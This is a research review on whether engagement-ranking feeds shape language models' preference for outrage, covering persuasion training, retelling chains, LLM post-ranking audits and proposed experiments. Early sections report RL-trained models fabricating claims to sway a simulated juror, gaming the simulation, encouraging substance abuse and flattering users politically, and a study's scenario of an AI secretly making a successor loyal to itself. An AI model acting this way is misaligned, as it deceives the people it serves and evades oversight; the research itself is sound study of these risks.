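reward = probability of conviction at the end − probability at the start

with a small bonus for using the right format. Like X's ranking formula, it has no term for accuracy.

After 100 training steps, the models had become much more persuasive. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10%, Qwen3 4B raised the probability by 49 points before training and by 86 points after. The number of claims it fabricated per trial rose from about one to more than six. Because the model had a complete list of evidence to work from, fabrication was easier to identify here than in most studies of persuasion.

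The models also fabricated more in two kinds of conversation they hadn't been trained on, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition. This is better evidence of a general tendency to fabricate than El and Zou's results are, because the behavior carried over to new subjects. But all three tasks involve persuading someone, so the results don't show that the models would invent facts for a user who only wanted information.

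Wei and colleagues compared arguments across thousands of trials, adjusting for the difficulty of each case. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror and false information were associated with some of the largest changes of mind, but so was logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could favour whichever was easiest to learn.

Some of what the models learned probably suits only a simulated audience. For example, they more often wrote "I urge you to update your belief", which makes sense when the juror is a program that reports a number after every message, but might seem strange to a human juror. Training on a simulated audience's approval may partly teach a model to exploit the simulation.

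Models trained against a stubborn juror used false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% for those trained against a neutral one. The researchers trained separate models against the two jurors, so each could have picked up a fixed habit that worked on its own juror. The difference therefore doesn't show that any one model chose its tactics to suit its audience, which would be the sign of a learned objective.

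As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, even when asked directly and outside the argument, so they may not have been lying on purpose. Training a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from telling the model which methods were acceptable, showing it a few honest examples and subtracting points for dishonesty, though these measures involved a trade-off between honesty and persuasiveness.

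In other experiments with simulated conversations, reported in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), reinforcement learning led models to encourage substance abuse and to give politically flattering answers. Earlier safety training could reduce or worsen this behaviour, depending on how the researchers had designed the environment.

### Why approval is a stronger treatment than a web corpus

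Text chosen by an audience gives a model a far more concentrated set of popular examples than web text does. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience had chosen every training example. By contrast, very popular tweets are rare in a random sample, and open web corpora contain little social media text of any kind.

The characters' choices also show the effect of the writing more clearly than likes on a real platform do. The characters all saw and compared the same two posts, written by the same author about the same article, so fame, subject and time of posting couldn't affect the result. Only the writing could. Likes depend on all of these, so a model that learns from popular tweets may learn more about what celebrities tweet about than about how to win people over.

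El and Zou trained the model on its own posts and tested it on the same task, with a prompt that asked for likes. A model that has only read popular posts would have to carry their style over to a different setting, such as answering a question about compost. Reinforcement learning differs even more from reading popular posts, because the model also learns from its failures.

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, whereas these experiments made small changes to finished models, so a weak tendency spread through a whole corpus of web text might have effects that a short experiment misses. But if training directly on approval increases invented numbers in one model and reduces them in another, a weaker form of the same pressure is unlikely to have a large and predictable effect on every model.

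These experiments are more informative about the label route, in which developers train on votes or engagement itself. Real engagement data can already replace a simulated audience. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model built from the records of a Chinese-language platform with 2.5 million users and 636 million interactions. Given a user's history, the model predicts whether that user will like, share, save or dislike a new item, and what comment they might leave. Its predictions can serve as a reward for training another model. A developer who trained a writing assistant this way would give it much the same target as an engagement ranker, without the assistant having to learn that target from popular posts.

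## Do released models favour outrage and sensation?

Models released to the public mostly write in a more positive tone than people do, and newer ones usually tone down emotional posts when they retell them. But when researchers ask which posts will get the most engagement, some of them pick more toxic and negative ones, so a model that writes calmly can still promote angry posts if it is used to select them. Testing the finished model alone can't show whether an engagement-ranking algorithm caused any of this.

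### What models write

Model-written text is more often neutral than human text, according to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of the research. Studies disagree about whether the rest is more positive or more negative, and genre seems to matter. In one study, AI-written news articles expressed less fear and anger than human-written articles. In another, AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

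Chatbots were more positive than people in several direct comparisons. *EmoXpt* (2025) compared people's tweets about generative AI with ChatGPT's responses. About 90% of the responses were positive, compared with 27% of the tweets. This gap probably exaggerates the general difference, because a polite response to a complaint is nearly always more positive than the complaint.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap between models and people, and one that varied more by model. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average sentiment of sentences was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o.

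*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that models in simulated conversations were also more positive than people in two collections of human chats, except for OpenAI's o3 on one collection. Both o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less positive than the models that don't reason at length before answering.

Sensational writing can still get a positive sentiment score, as a breathless advertisement would. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives some reason to worry that models write this way. When models edited essays by people, positive language increased by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. However, the researchers counted words using an emotion dictionary, a method that can't detect whether a claim is exaggerated.

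In all these studies, someone gave the model a task. Posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, are closer to what models write when nobody asks for a particular text, although the agents' owners can still instruct them. Brach and colleagues found that agents there write agreeable, cooperative posts unless something, such as a strong system prompt, pushes them another way. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which rewards such text.

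### What models keep when they retell a story

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person sees only that retelling, and so on. Researchers then check which details survived.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five earlier experiments on people. They asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, gave it back its own summary with the same request, and repeated this for three steps. They ran five of these chains per experiment.

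In one story, a girl flying to Australia sat near a man with a nasty cold but was also upgraded to business class. The share of negative details that ChatGPT retained was about 12 percentage points higher than the share of positive ones. It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For example, it more often interpreted a man who "takes an old woman's bag" as a thief than as a helper.

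Other preferences were stronger. ChatGPT favoured social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, over non-social information by 32 points. In reports about products, it favoured warnings of danger over other statements by 52 points. The preference for warnings isn't necessarily sensationalism, because the prompt said a friend wanted to buy the product, and a warning that a running shoe can cause sprained ankles is worth keeping in that case.

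Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single request was enough to reveal the biases. These biases concern which events ChatGPT kept, not how emotionally it described them. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found, from ratings by 1,068 people, that the overall emotion of ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable. The suggested explanation is that ChatGPT keeps negative details but adds new material that balances them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's method wouldn't detect these additions, because they counted only what survived from the original.

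Later experiments used longer chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through 50 steps with each of six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. The models had to rephrase each text, continue it, or take inspiration from it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Texts also became more positive when the models continued or took inspiration from them than when the models rephrased them.

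Perez and colleagues estimated where the texts were heading by fitting a straight line:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings every text towards the same score, I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.01 and s is 0.1. If a text's toxicity starts at 0.9, it would fall to 0.1 after one chain and 0.02 after two, eventually settling at about 0.011.

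Perez and colleagues also compared the base versions of two models, which had only been pretrained, with the versions tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly changed how toxic or positive the texts ended up. If pretraining had given these models a strong tendency towards toxic writing, the base versions' texts should have drifted that way. They suggest that filtering of the pretraining data may explain why this didn't happen.

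Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each version. At every step, they prompted the model to pass on the important parts to another AI agent, and in a final step, to share the message with a human reader. The table shows how often a language model acting as judge still identified the original emotion.

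| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The disgusted post, which contained the most explicit moral condemnation, usually became hopeful or anxious. Anger persisted much more often, except when the model wrote for a person, when 37% of the angry posts became hopeful. An engagement ranker that favours outrage would reward the opposite change.

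Strong emotion of any kind also faded. In a separate test with five levels of excitement about a new job, the most intense post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. However, asking for "the important parts" encourages a model to drop emotional language, and all the posts were about the same career change.

A calm retelling can still mislead by leaving out details, a problem that emotion scores don't measure. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's test with a news article, only about 9 of its 26 marked details survived, and hedges and supporting evidence disappeared faster than names and places. Across their experiments, people found the relayed texts more credible but remembered fewer facts.

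Neither Perez and colleagues nor Ghafouri and Ferrara reran the stories from the 2023 study. We therefore can't tell whether newer models have lost ChatGPT's preference for bad news or whether the different texts and prompts explain the results.

### What models choose when they rank posts

Choosing posts is the task closest to what a ranker does, and platforms have begun to use language models for it. Bluesky offers a feed builder powered by Claude. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) gave three models sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked them to pick the best ten from each set. The models saw only the text, without authors' names or engagement counts. Six prompts set different criteria, such as choosing informative posts or those that would get the most likes, shares and comments.

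The table shows how the chosen posts differed from the average available post. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and sentiment from −1 to 1.

| Change in average score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, engaging posts | +0.138 | +0.028 | +0.120 |
| Toxicity, informative posts | −0.103 | −0.055 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment, engaging posts | −0.153 | −0.027 | −0.134 |

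The posts that Claude picked as engaging were about twice as toxic as the average across the three platforms, which was 0.13. When prompted to pick informative posts, Claude avoided toxic ones almost as strongly as it had favoured them when picking engaging posts.

Pagan and colleagues' main finding is that the models preferred polarising posts under nearly every prompt. Even "Rank these posts" raised the average polarisation score by 0.208, almost as much as a request for posts that would start a debate (0.231). But the same classifier that scored polarisation also sorted posts by topic, and the two results are suspiciously similar:

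| Platform | Average polarisation score | Share of posts about news and social issues |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 44.6% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 77.5% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82.3% |

The score may therefore largely measure whether a post is about the news. If so, a model that prefers a report on a housing shortage to a photograph of someone's lunch would appear to favour polarisation.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), a second audit, measured the preference for news directly, using 10,000 posts by 1,000 survey respondents. With the neutral prompt, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts the models chose than among those they rejected. The models also tended to choose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. News is often bad, so some of the negativity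 may come from the choice of topic. Topic explained about 4.4% of the variation in what the models chose, compared with 1.4% for sentiment.

The second audit also tested the models with each post's likes and retweets visible. The posts they chose then averaged 7.8 likes, up from 2.8 when the models saw only the text. A language model can therefore repeat an earlier ranker's choices by reading engagement counts in its prompt, even if it learned nothing about engagement in training.

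AI agents also vote on Moltbook, where they seem more reluctant to criticise than eager to reward outrage. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted 3.16 million upvotes on posts and only 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes therefore made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with typically 10% to 20% on Reddit. According to Brach and colleagues, agreeable posts attract upvotes, and agents then drift further towards seeking approval. A developer who selected popular Moltbook posts for training would probably get flattering text rather than angry text.

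### Knowing what is popular and preferring it

Predicting which headline got more clicks is a different task from advising someone which headline to publish. A model might correctly predict that the sensational headline got more clicks and still recommend publishing the plain one.

Researchers often ask models which text drew more engagement. For example, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) shows models two headlines from the Upworthy experiments and asks which had the higher click rate. Choosing the more sensational headline wouldn't show that a model prefers sensation, since that headline may have had the higher click rate.

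Predicting clicks doesn't require a chatbot. *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a small language model, fine-tuned to pick the winners of headline tests, with a simpler system that converts each headline to a list of numbers and estimates its click rate. The simpler system did 7.09% better, and it can identify clickbait without any tendency to write or recommend it.

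Models can learn what is popular from how often a corpus mentions it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the training data of Ai2's open models. They asked the models which of two names was more popular. Rankings based on the larger model's answers had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions. The sample deliberately combined very common names with very rare ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the common names alone, the correlation was 0.51. The study tests the models' knowledge of fame, so it doesn't show that they favour famous things when fame is irrelevant.

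The audits of post selection mix prediction with preference. Asking a model for engaging posts asks it to predict what will get reactions, so the toxic choices may reflect that prediction. Claude and Gemini avoided toxic posts when asked for informative ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for toxicity. The neutral prompt is a better test of preference, but it also told the models to rank posts by relevance without saying to whom, and choosing news is a reasonable guess in that case.

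The models may also be wrong about which posts get engagement. They chose more positive and less polarising posts when asked for ones that would go viral than when asked for ones that would get likes, shares and comments, although the two requests mean nearly the same thing. Perhaps text about "going viral" discusses cute animals more often, and arguments less often, than text about "engagement" does. In the second audit, when models chose posts from the text alone, the number of likes a post had received explained only 0.3% of the variation in their choices.

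A cleaner test would show a model pairs of equally accurate headlines, one sensational and one plain, and ask which would get more clicks and which it would recommend. If the model predicts more clicks for the sensational headline but recommends the plain one, its prediction reflects what is popular rather than what it favours.

### Do tendencies from pretraining survive post-training?

An assistant's pleasant tone might hide a tendency that the model learned in pretraining. The best controlled evidence on whether such tendencies survive later training is about AI behaviour rather than outrage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave worse after being trained on text about AI systems that behave badly.

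The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DataComp-LM corpus. They trained one model on the ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well.

The models then answered questions that made them choose between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to themselves. The researchers had written the invented documents to match one set of questions but not a second set, which they held out. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

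| Pretraining text | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the other questions. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The difference from pretraining persisted: when a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on the bad examples now did better than the ordinary one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour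 may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Research on toxic text suggests the same. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Outraged posts might likewise help a model learn what to avoid, so more outrage in a corpus might not always mean more in the assistant's replies.

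Adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training gave a harmful-choice rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. A small amount of text near the end of pretraining can therefore have an effect that lasts through post-training.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and used multiple-choice questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their documents were also about AI systems, and the model was asked to answer the questions as an AI system. An angry post about a football referee doesn't describe how an AI assistant behaves, so it is likely to influence the assistant less than those documents did.

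Other studies find that pretraining still affects models after later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned different pretrained models on each other's instruction data. The models' cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, depended more on the original model than on the instructions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained to score answers keep some values of the pretrained models they started from. Developers use these scores to train assistants, so a tendency from pretraining could influence the process meant to correct it.

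Post-training can also create or greatly strengthen a bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, made a model change an answer it would otherwise get right. The rate was 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after the first stage of post-training. Someone who tested only the finished assistant might wrongly attribute the whole effect to the web text.

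Even a base model doesn't always reflect only what people wrote. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. A base model trained on such data can pick up an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins.

### Why a human-like bias doesn't identify a ranker

People show many of the same biases when they retell stories in a laboratory, where no feed selects what they read. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes transmission-chain studies in which people favoured negative, social and stereotypical information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think ChatGPT acquired its biases from text that people with these biases wrote and passed on. That text could have come from novels, gossip columns and newspapers.

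The 2023 result would therefore be unsurprising with or without engagement ranking. If a model had a 90% chance of favouring negative details whether or not a ranker had influenced its training text, finding the bias would not change the odds that a ranker had influenced that text. Ranking could have made the bias stronger, but we can't tell from the 12-point difference in ChatGPT how large the bias would have been without it.

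Some biases probably have nothing to do with feeds. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between comparable items, one described by a language model and the other by a person. The models preferred the AI-described items more often than people did. If a model used as a ranker promotes a polished post, it may be favouring prose like its own.

The cheerful tone of chatbots doesn't rule out an influence from engagement-ranking algorithms. Models may have learned a tendency towards outrage that post-training then hid, or they may never have learned one from their training text, and the assistant could sound the same in both cases.

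## How could the ranker's effect be separated from human tendencies?

A ranker learns from people's reactions, so what it promotes overlaps with what its audience likes. If a model trained on ranked text writes provocatively, the ranker may be responsible, or people may write and reward provocative text however their feeds are ordered. Training one model on popular posts and another on ignored ones doesn't show which explanation is right. In the Brain Rot study, for example, the popular tweets were also much shorter and may have come from more famous people.

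Comparing two feeds for the same person controls for which accounts that person follows, but Milli and colleagues point out that this leaves two explanations for why a ranker picks the angriest posts from those accounts. The ranker may be exploiting a reflex, or it may be picking what the person would have chosen if Twitter let people select individual posts.

A clean test has to change the ranker and keep the people the same. No one seems to have done this for a language model's training data, but several designs come close, and researchers have already collected some of the data those designs need.

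### What exactly is the ranker's effect?

The effect is a difference between two models:

ranker's effect = B(model trained on the actual corpus) − B(model trained on the chronological corpus)

B is a measured behaviour, such as how often a model recommends the more inflammatory of two equally accurate headlines. The chronological corpus is the text developers would have collected if platforms had always used chronological feeds. Both models have the same data filters, training and post-training, and B is averaged over several training runs.

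Anything people would do under either feed, such as sharing gossip if they do so in any case, appears in both corpora and cancels out. But the effect still includes human tastes that the ranker amplifies. Without reactions to learn from, the ranker would have nothing to amplify, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the amplification is due to the ranker rather than its audience.

A chronological feed is a convenient benchmark because some platforms offer one, but a different benchmark would give a different answer.

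As an invented example, suppose angry posts are 10% of what people write today and twice as likely as other posts to enter a corpus. Suppose also that under chronological feeds they would be 8% of what people write and 1.5 times as likely as other posts to enter it.

| | Angry share of writing | Relative chance of collection | Angry share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds | 8% | 1.5 | 11.5% |
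| Only the writing changes | 10% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| Ranked feeds | 10% | 2 | 18.2% |

The ranker adds 6.6 percentage points in total, 2.7 through adaptation and 3.9 through selection. Changing collection first would give 3.3 points for selection and 3.4 for adaptation, so the order of the calculation slightly affects the split between the two routes but not the total.

Nobody can observe the chronological corpus. Each of these designs replaces it with something researchers can obtain:

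| Design | Comparison | Main assumption | Main weakness | Route tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds | Posts from ranked and chronological feeds of the same users | Developers tend to collect what feeds show | Writers in both feeds have already adapted | Selection |
| Before and after | The same authors before and after a ranker changes | Their writing would otherwise have followed the same trend as a control | Other events may coincide with the change | Adaptation |
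| Exposure and appeal | Four sets of posts, promoted or not and appealing or not | People outside a feed can judge appeal | Years of ranked feeds may have shaped their taste | Selection, with a variant for labels |
| Pre-feed models | Models trained on old and recent text | Ranking is the main relevant difference | Much else has changed too | All three together |

### Training on paired feeds

The simplest design is to train one copy of a model on posts from people's ranked feeds and another on posts from the same people's chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues' 806 participants supplied about 8,000 tweets from each feed. At 40 tokens per tweet, that is 320,000 tokens, about a quarter of one Brain Rot training set. Gauthier and colleagues collected 268,000 posts per feed, which would give more than ten million tokens at the same length.

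Leaving out posts from strangers, as Epstein and colleagues did, limits the comparison to what the ranker does with the same pool of posts. Each post should also appear only once in the training set, no matter how many feeds it topped.

The result would be close to an upper limit on the effect of selection, because the design assumes that only posts near the top of a feed enter the corpus, whereas a developer who scrapes everything also collects the low-ranked posts. The design can't detect adaptation. If ten years of ranking have made everyone on the platform more combative, both feeds contain the combative posts and the difference between them may be small.

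### The same authors before and after a change

To measure how writers adapt to a ranker, researchers need a change in the ranker and text by the same writers that it doesn't distribute, such as print headlines. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers, then linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content.

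Shen measured slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used a headline's phrases more, then compared the slant of each article's Facebook post with that of its print headline. In the three weeks before the announcement, the gap between the two was 0.71 units wider for each extra unit of print slant. In the three weeks after, it was 0.41 units wider. The gap in sentiment, or emotional tone, didn't change detectably.

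At the same time, average views per post fell by about 27%, from 100,000 to 73,000. Engagement per view and the number of posts per day stayed much the same. This suggests that the editors were responding to the ranker and not to a sudden change in their readers.

However, posts could move closer to print without becoming more moderate. In another of Shen's regressions, a post's degree of slant was more strongly linked to that of its print headline after the announcement. Editors may have stopped rewriting headlines for Facebook, including those that were slanted in print.

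The slant measure is also crude. It rates the *New York Times* headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning (−7.17) and the print version, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", as neutral. Many readers would find "dismantling" more loaded than "repeal". The first headline presumably got its score because Democrats use the law's full name more often.

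Shen then tried to separate the ranker's taste from the readers'. Facebook decides who views a post, and the people who view it decide whether to react, so Shen used views to estimate the ranker's preferences and engagement per view to estimate the readers'. In the model, readers favour posts that match their own politics and posts that are unusual for the outlet. The ranker's score has three relevant parts:

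- the benefit readers are expected to get from the post
- an extra weight on how well its slant matches the reader's politics
- an extra weight on how far its slant departs from the outlet's usual one

If the ranker followed only readers' tastes, both extra weights would be zero. Shen estimates that Facebook roughly tripled the return to slant that readers' preferences alone would produce, and that removing the extra weight would eliminate about 90% of the slant newspapers add online.

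This is the most direct attempt to separate the ranker's effect from readers' tendencies, but engagement per view reflects both, because the ranker chooses which readers see a post. If it becomes better at finding people who enjoy partisan headlines, engagement per view rises even if nobody's taste has changed. Views also depend partly on readers, because sharing a post shows it to more people. The factor of three therefore depends heavily on the model.

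A ranker can also push writers towards more serious work. Facebook changed its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour informative news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the changes led the newspapers to post about 30% more substantive political news. The increase was fairly balanced between parties, although the Left Party, which had received little coverage before, gained more than the others.

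Without a print edition for comparison, researchers have to forecast what would have happened if the ranking had not changed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) fits a statistical model to the period before each of three ranking changes and compares its forecast with what followed. After Facebook began favouring posts by friends and family in June 2016, pages made more political posts than forecast, both in number and as a share of all their posts. But a presidential election was five months away, and a forecast based on quieter months could easily have been too low.

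A platform change is most useful for separating the two effects if it alters what the platform rewards. Callum Shaw found that one Facebook update increased engagement with more divisive news articles, especially less reliable ones. Shaw advises caution because a language model estimated how divisive each article was. A study could check whether the outlets that gained most from the update then published more of these articles.

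None of these studies trained a language model. Shen's main estimate comes from 3,202 posts, which are too few to train one. A practical approach would be to measure how much the ranker changed the writing, then build two large corpora that differ by that amount and train a model on each.

Researchers could also randomise the feedback that writers get. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes browser extensions that push chosen posts down a feed, for example by 100 places, and advises recording what users see in their place. An experiment would have to alter the feeds of many of a writer's readers to change the feedback that writer gets. This might work in a small community whose members mostly read one another.

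### Crossing exposure with appeal

Popular posts tend to be ones that the ranker promotes and that readers also find attractive. A two-by-two design separates these properties by including posts that have one without the other, which requires a measure of each property.

For exposure, a platform or a large panel of users could calculate how much the ranker promoted a post among its author's followers:

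lift = log(share of ranked feeds showing the post / share of chronological feeds showing it)

If 6% of followers see a post near the top of their ranked feed and 2% would see it near the top of a chronological one, its lift is the natural log of 6/2, or about 1.1. View counts are easier to get but less suitable, because they also rise when people share a post by hand.

To measure appeal, researchers would ask people to read each post outside any feed, without the author's name or the number of likes, and say whether they would want to see more like it. Language models could rate posts more cheaply, but their ratings may reflect the ranked text they were trained on, a circularity that also affects simulated users. Human raters have a similar problem. Someone who has spent ten years on X may have come to like what X promotes, in which case part of the ranker's effect would be wrongly attributed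 to appeal.

The researchers would then match posts across the four sets on length, topic, date and the author's follower count, so that none of these could explain a difference between the models.

Matching the promoted and comparison sets on anger would be a mistake because, if the ranker promotes angry posts, matching would remove the effect under study. Matching on topic would also remove some of the effect if the ranker promotes politics. A sensible approach would be to run the experiment with and without topic matching and report both results.

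To study the selection route, researchers have to look at the choices the ranker actually makes. Randomly promoting posts wouldn't help, because promotion doesn't change the words of a post already written. Randomly promoted posts would contain the same mixture of text as the rest, so a model trained on them should behave no differently.

Each set would need about 30,000 posts of 40 tokens to reach 1.2 million tokens, roughly the size used in the Brain Rot study. Three ratings per post would mean 360,000 ratings for the four sets, and more in practice because many posts would have no match. A fifth set of the same size, made of ordinary prose such as encyclopedia articles, would show what further training does without social media text.

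Each base model would train on each set with several random seeds. Four base models, five sets and five seeds make 100 training runs. Several base models are necessary because Llama 3 8B reacted much more strongly than the others in the Brain Rot study. All the trained models should then get the same instruction tuning.

Most of the test prompts should not resemble social media. A model could write about library opening hours, answer a question about compost, or advise an editor on headlines. A few prompts should resemble posts, to check that the models learned something from the training. If the models write the same posts as before, finding no change on the other prompts is only weak evidence about the ranker's effect.

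Here are some invented results for one base model. The percentages are how often it recommends the more inflammatory of two accurate headlines:

| | Promoted by the ranker | Not promoted |
|---|---|---|
| High appeal | 34% | 30% |
| Low appeal | 28% | 24% |

Promotion adds 4 percentage points at either level of appeal, and appeal adds 6 points with or without promotion. Researchers who compared only popular posts with unpopular ones would find a difference of 10 points and might attribute all of it to the ranker. If the model trained on ordinary prose scored 21%, then even the least popular posts would have added 3 points.

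Chance differences between training runs limit how small an effect the experiment can detect. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate of the promotion effect has a standard error of about 0.9 points:

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.9

Two of the four sets contain promoted posts, so ten runs use promoted posts and ten don't. That is enough to detect an effect of 4 points, but not one of 1 point. Asking each model thousands of questions makes its score more precise, but detecting the smaller effect would still require more runs.

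A variant of this experiment would test whether ranking affects models through the labels used to train them. Researchers would label the same pairs of Reddit answers twice, once by karma and once by the outside raters, then train an assistant on each set of labels. The text would be identical, so any consistent difference between the assistants would come from the labels. To isolate the part of that difference due to ranking, researchers would also need votes from readers who saw the answers in random or chronological order.

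### Models that have never read a feed

Engagement rankers could not have influenced text written before they existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a web corpus, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Outsiders could already compare the two models, since a version of the twin can be downloaded from Hugging Face as *talkie web 13b base hf*.

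*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard's library. Old text is scarcer in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

These models are better for ruling out the ranker as a necessary cause than for measuring its effect. If talkie recommended inflammatory headlines as often as its twin did, feeds wouldn't be needed to explain the habit, since the newspapers of Pulitzer and Hearst could have been enough. If the twin recommended them more often, ranked feeds could be the cause, but so could television, advertising, comment sections or a century of changes in manners.

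The twins also differ in ability. Software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. A model that can't tell which of two headlines is inflammatory will choose between them at random, which could be mistaken for restraint.

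GPT-2 XL, which was trained on the Reddit-linked pages in WebText, might be a useful third model. Luo and colleagues report that it scored 48.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, while talkie scored 49.8%. Their similar ability makes it easier to compare how the two models write, although GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters.

Post-training can reintroduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier, smaller version wrote listicles after reinforcement learning. Its intended pretraining corpus had no web pages, but it picked up this popular web format in post-training. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by allowing only answers made from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Researchers could compare the twin models before post-training, or give both this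 restricted form of post-training.

Some later text also gets into the corpora, often through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. This leakage is a serious problem for testing whether a model can predict the future, but it probably matters less here, because a scholarly introduction is unlikely to resemble posts in a feed.

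Some of the habits that models share may not come from the web. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, also scores how authentically human their writing seems. Talkie's base model, which was trained on old books and newspapers, scored 32.6, not far above Gemini 3.7 Flash at 27.4 and Kimi K3 at 24.0. If Talkie still sounds like a language model, researchers shouldn't attribute every odd feature of its web-trained twin's prose to web text.

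Using more recent cutoffs would remove a century of other changes from the comparison. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, the period when feed ranking spread. The GPT-style models in this series started at 124 million parameters, which is too small to give useful advice about headlines. Luo and colleagues mention similar series with up to 4 billion. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that wrong publication dates can let later text into these corpora too.

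A steady rise in anger across the series would prove little, since news headlines had been growing angrier since 2000. A sudden rise around 2016, when Twitter and Instagram switched to engagement ranking, would be more suggestive, but the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election also happened that year. Researchers could train separate models on text from platforms that switched and from forums that stayed chronological. The same political events affected both, so a rise only in the models trained on platforms that switched would be better evidence of a ranking effect.

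### Recovering a reward from two models

Once researchers have two models, they can work out what kind of selection would turn one into the other. Under exponential tilting, the second model's probability for a text x is

p₁(x) = p₀(x) e^r(x) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) + log Z

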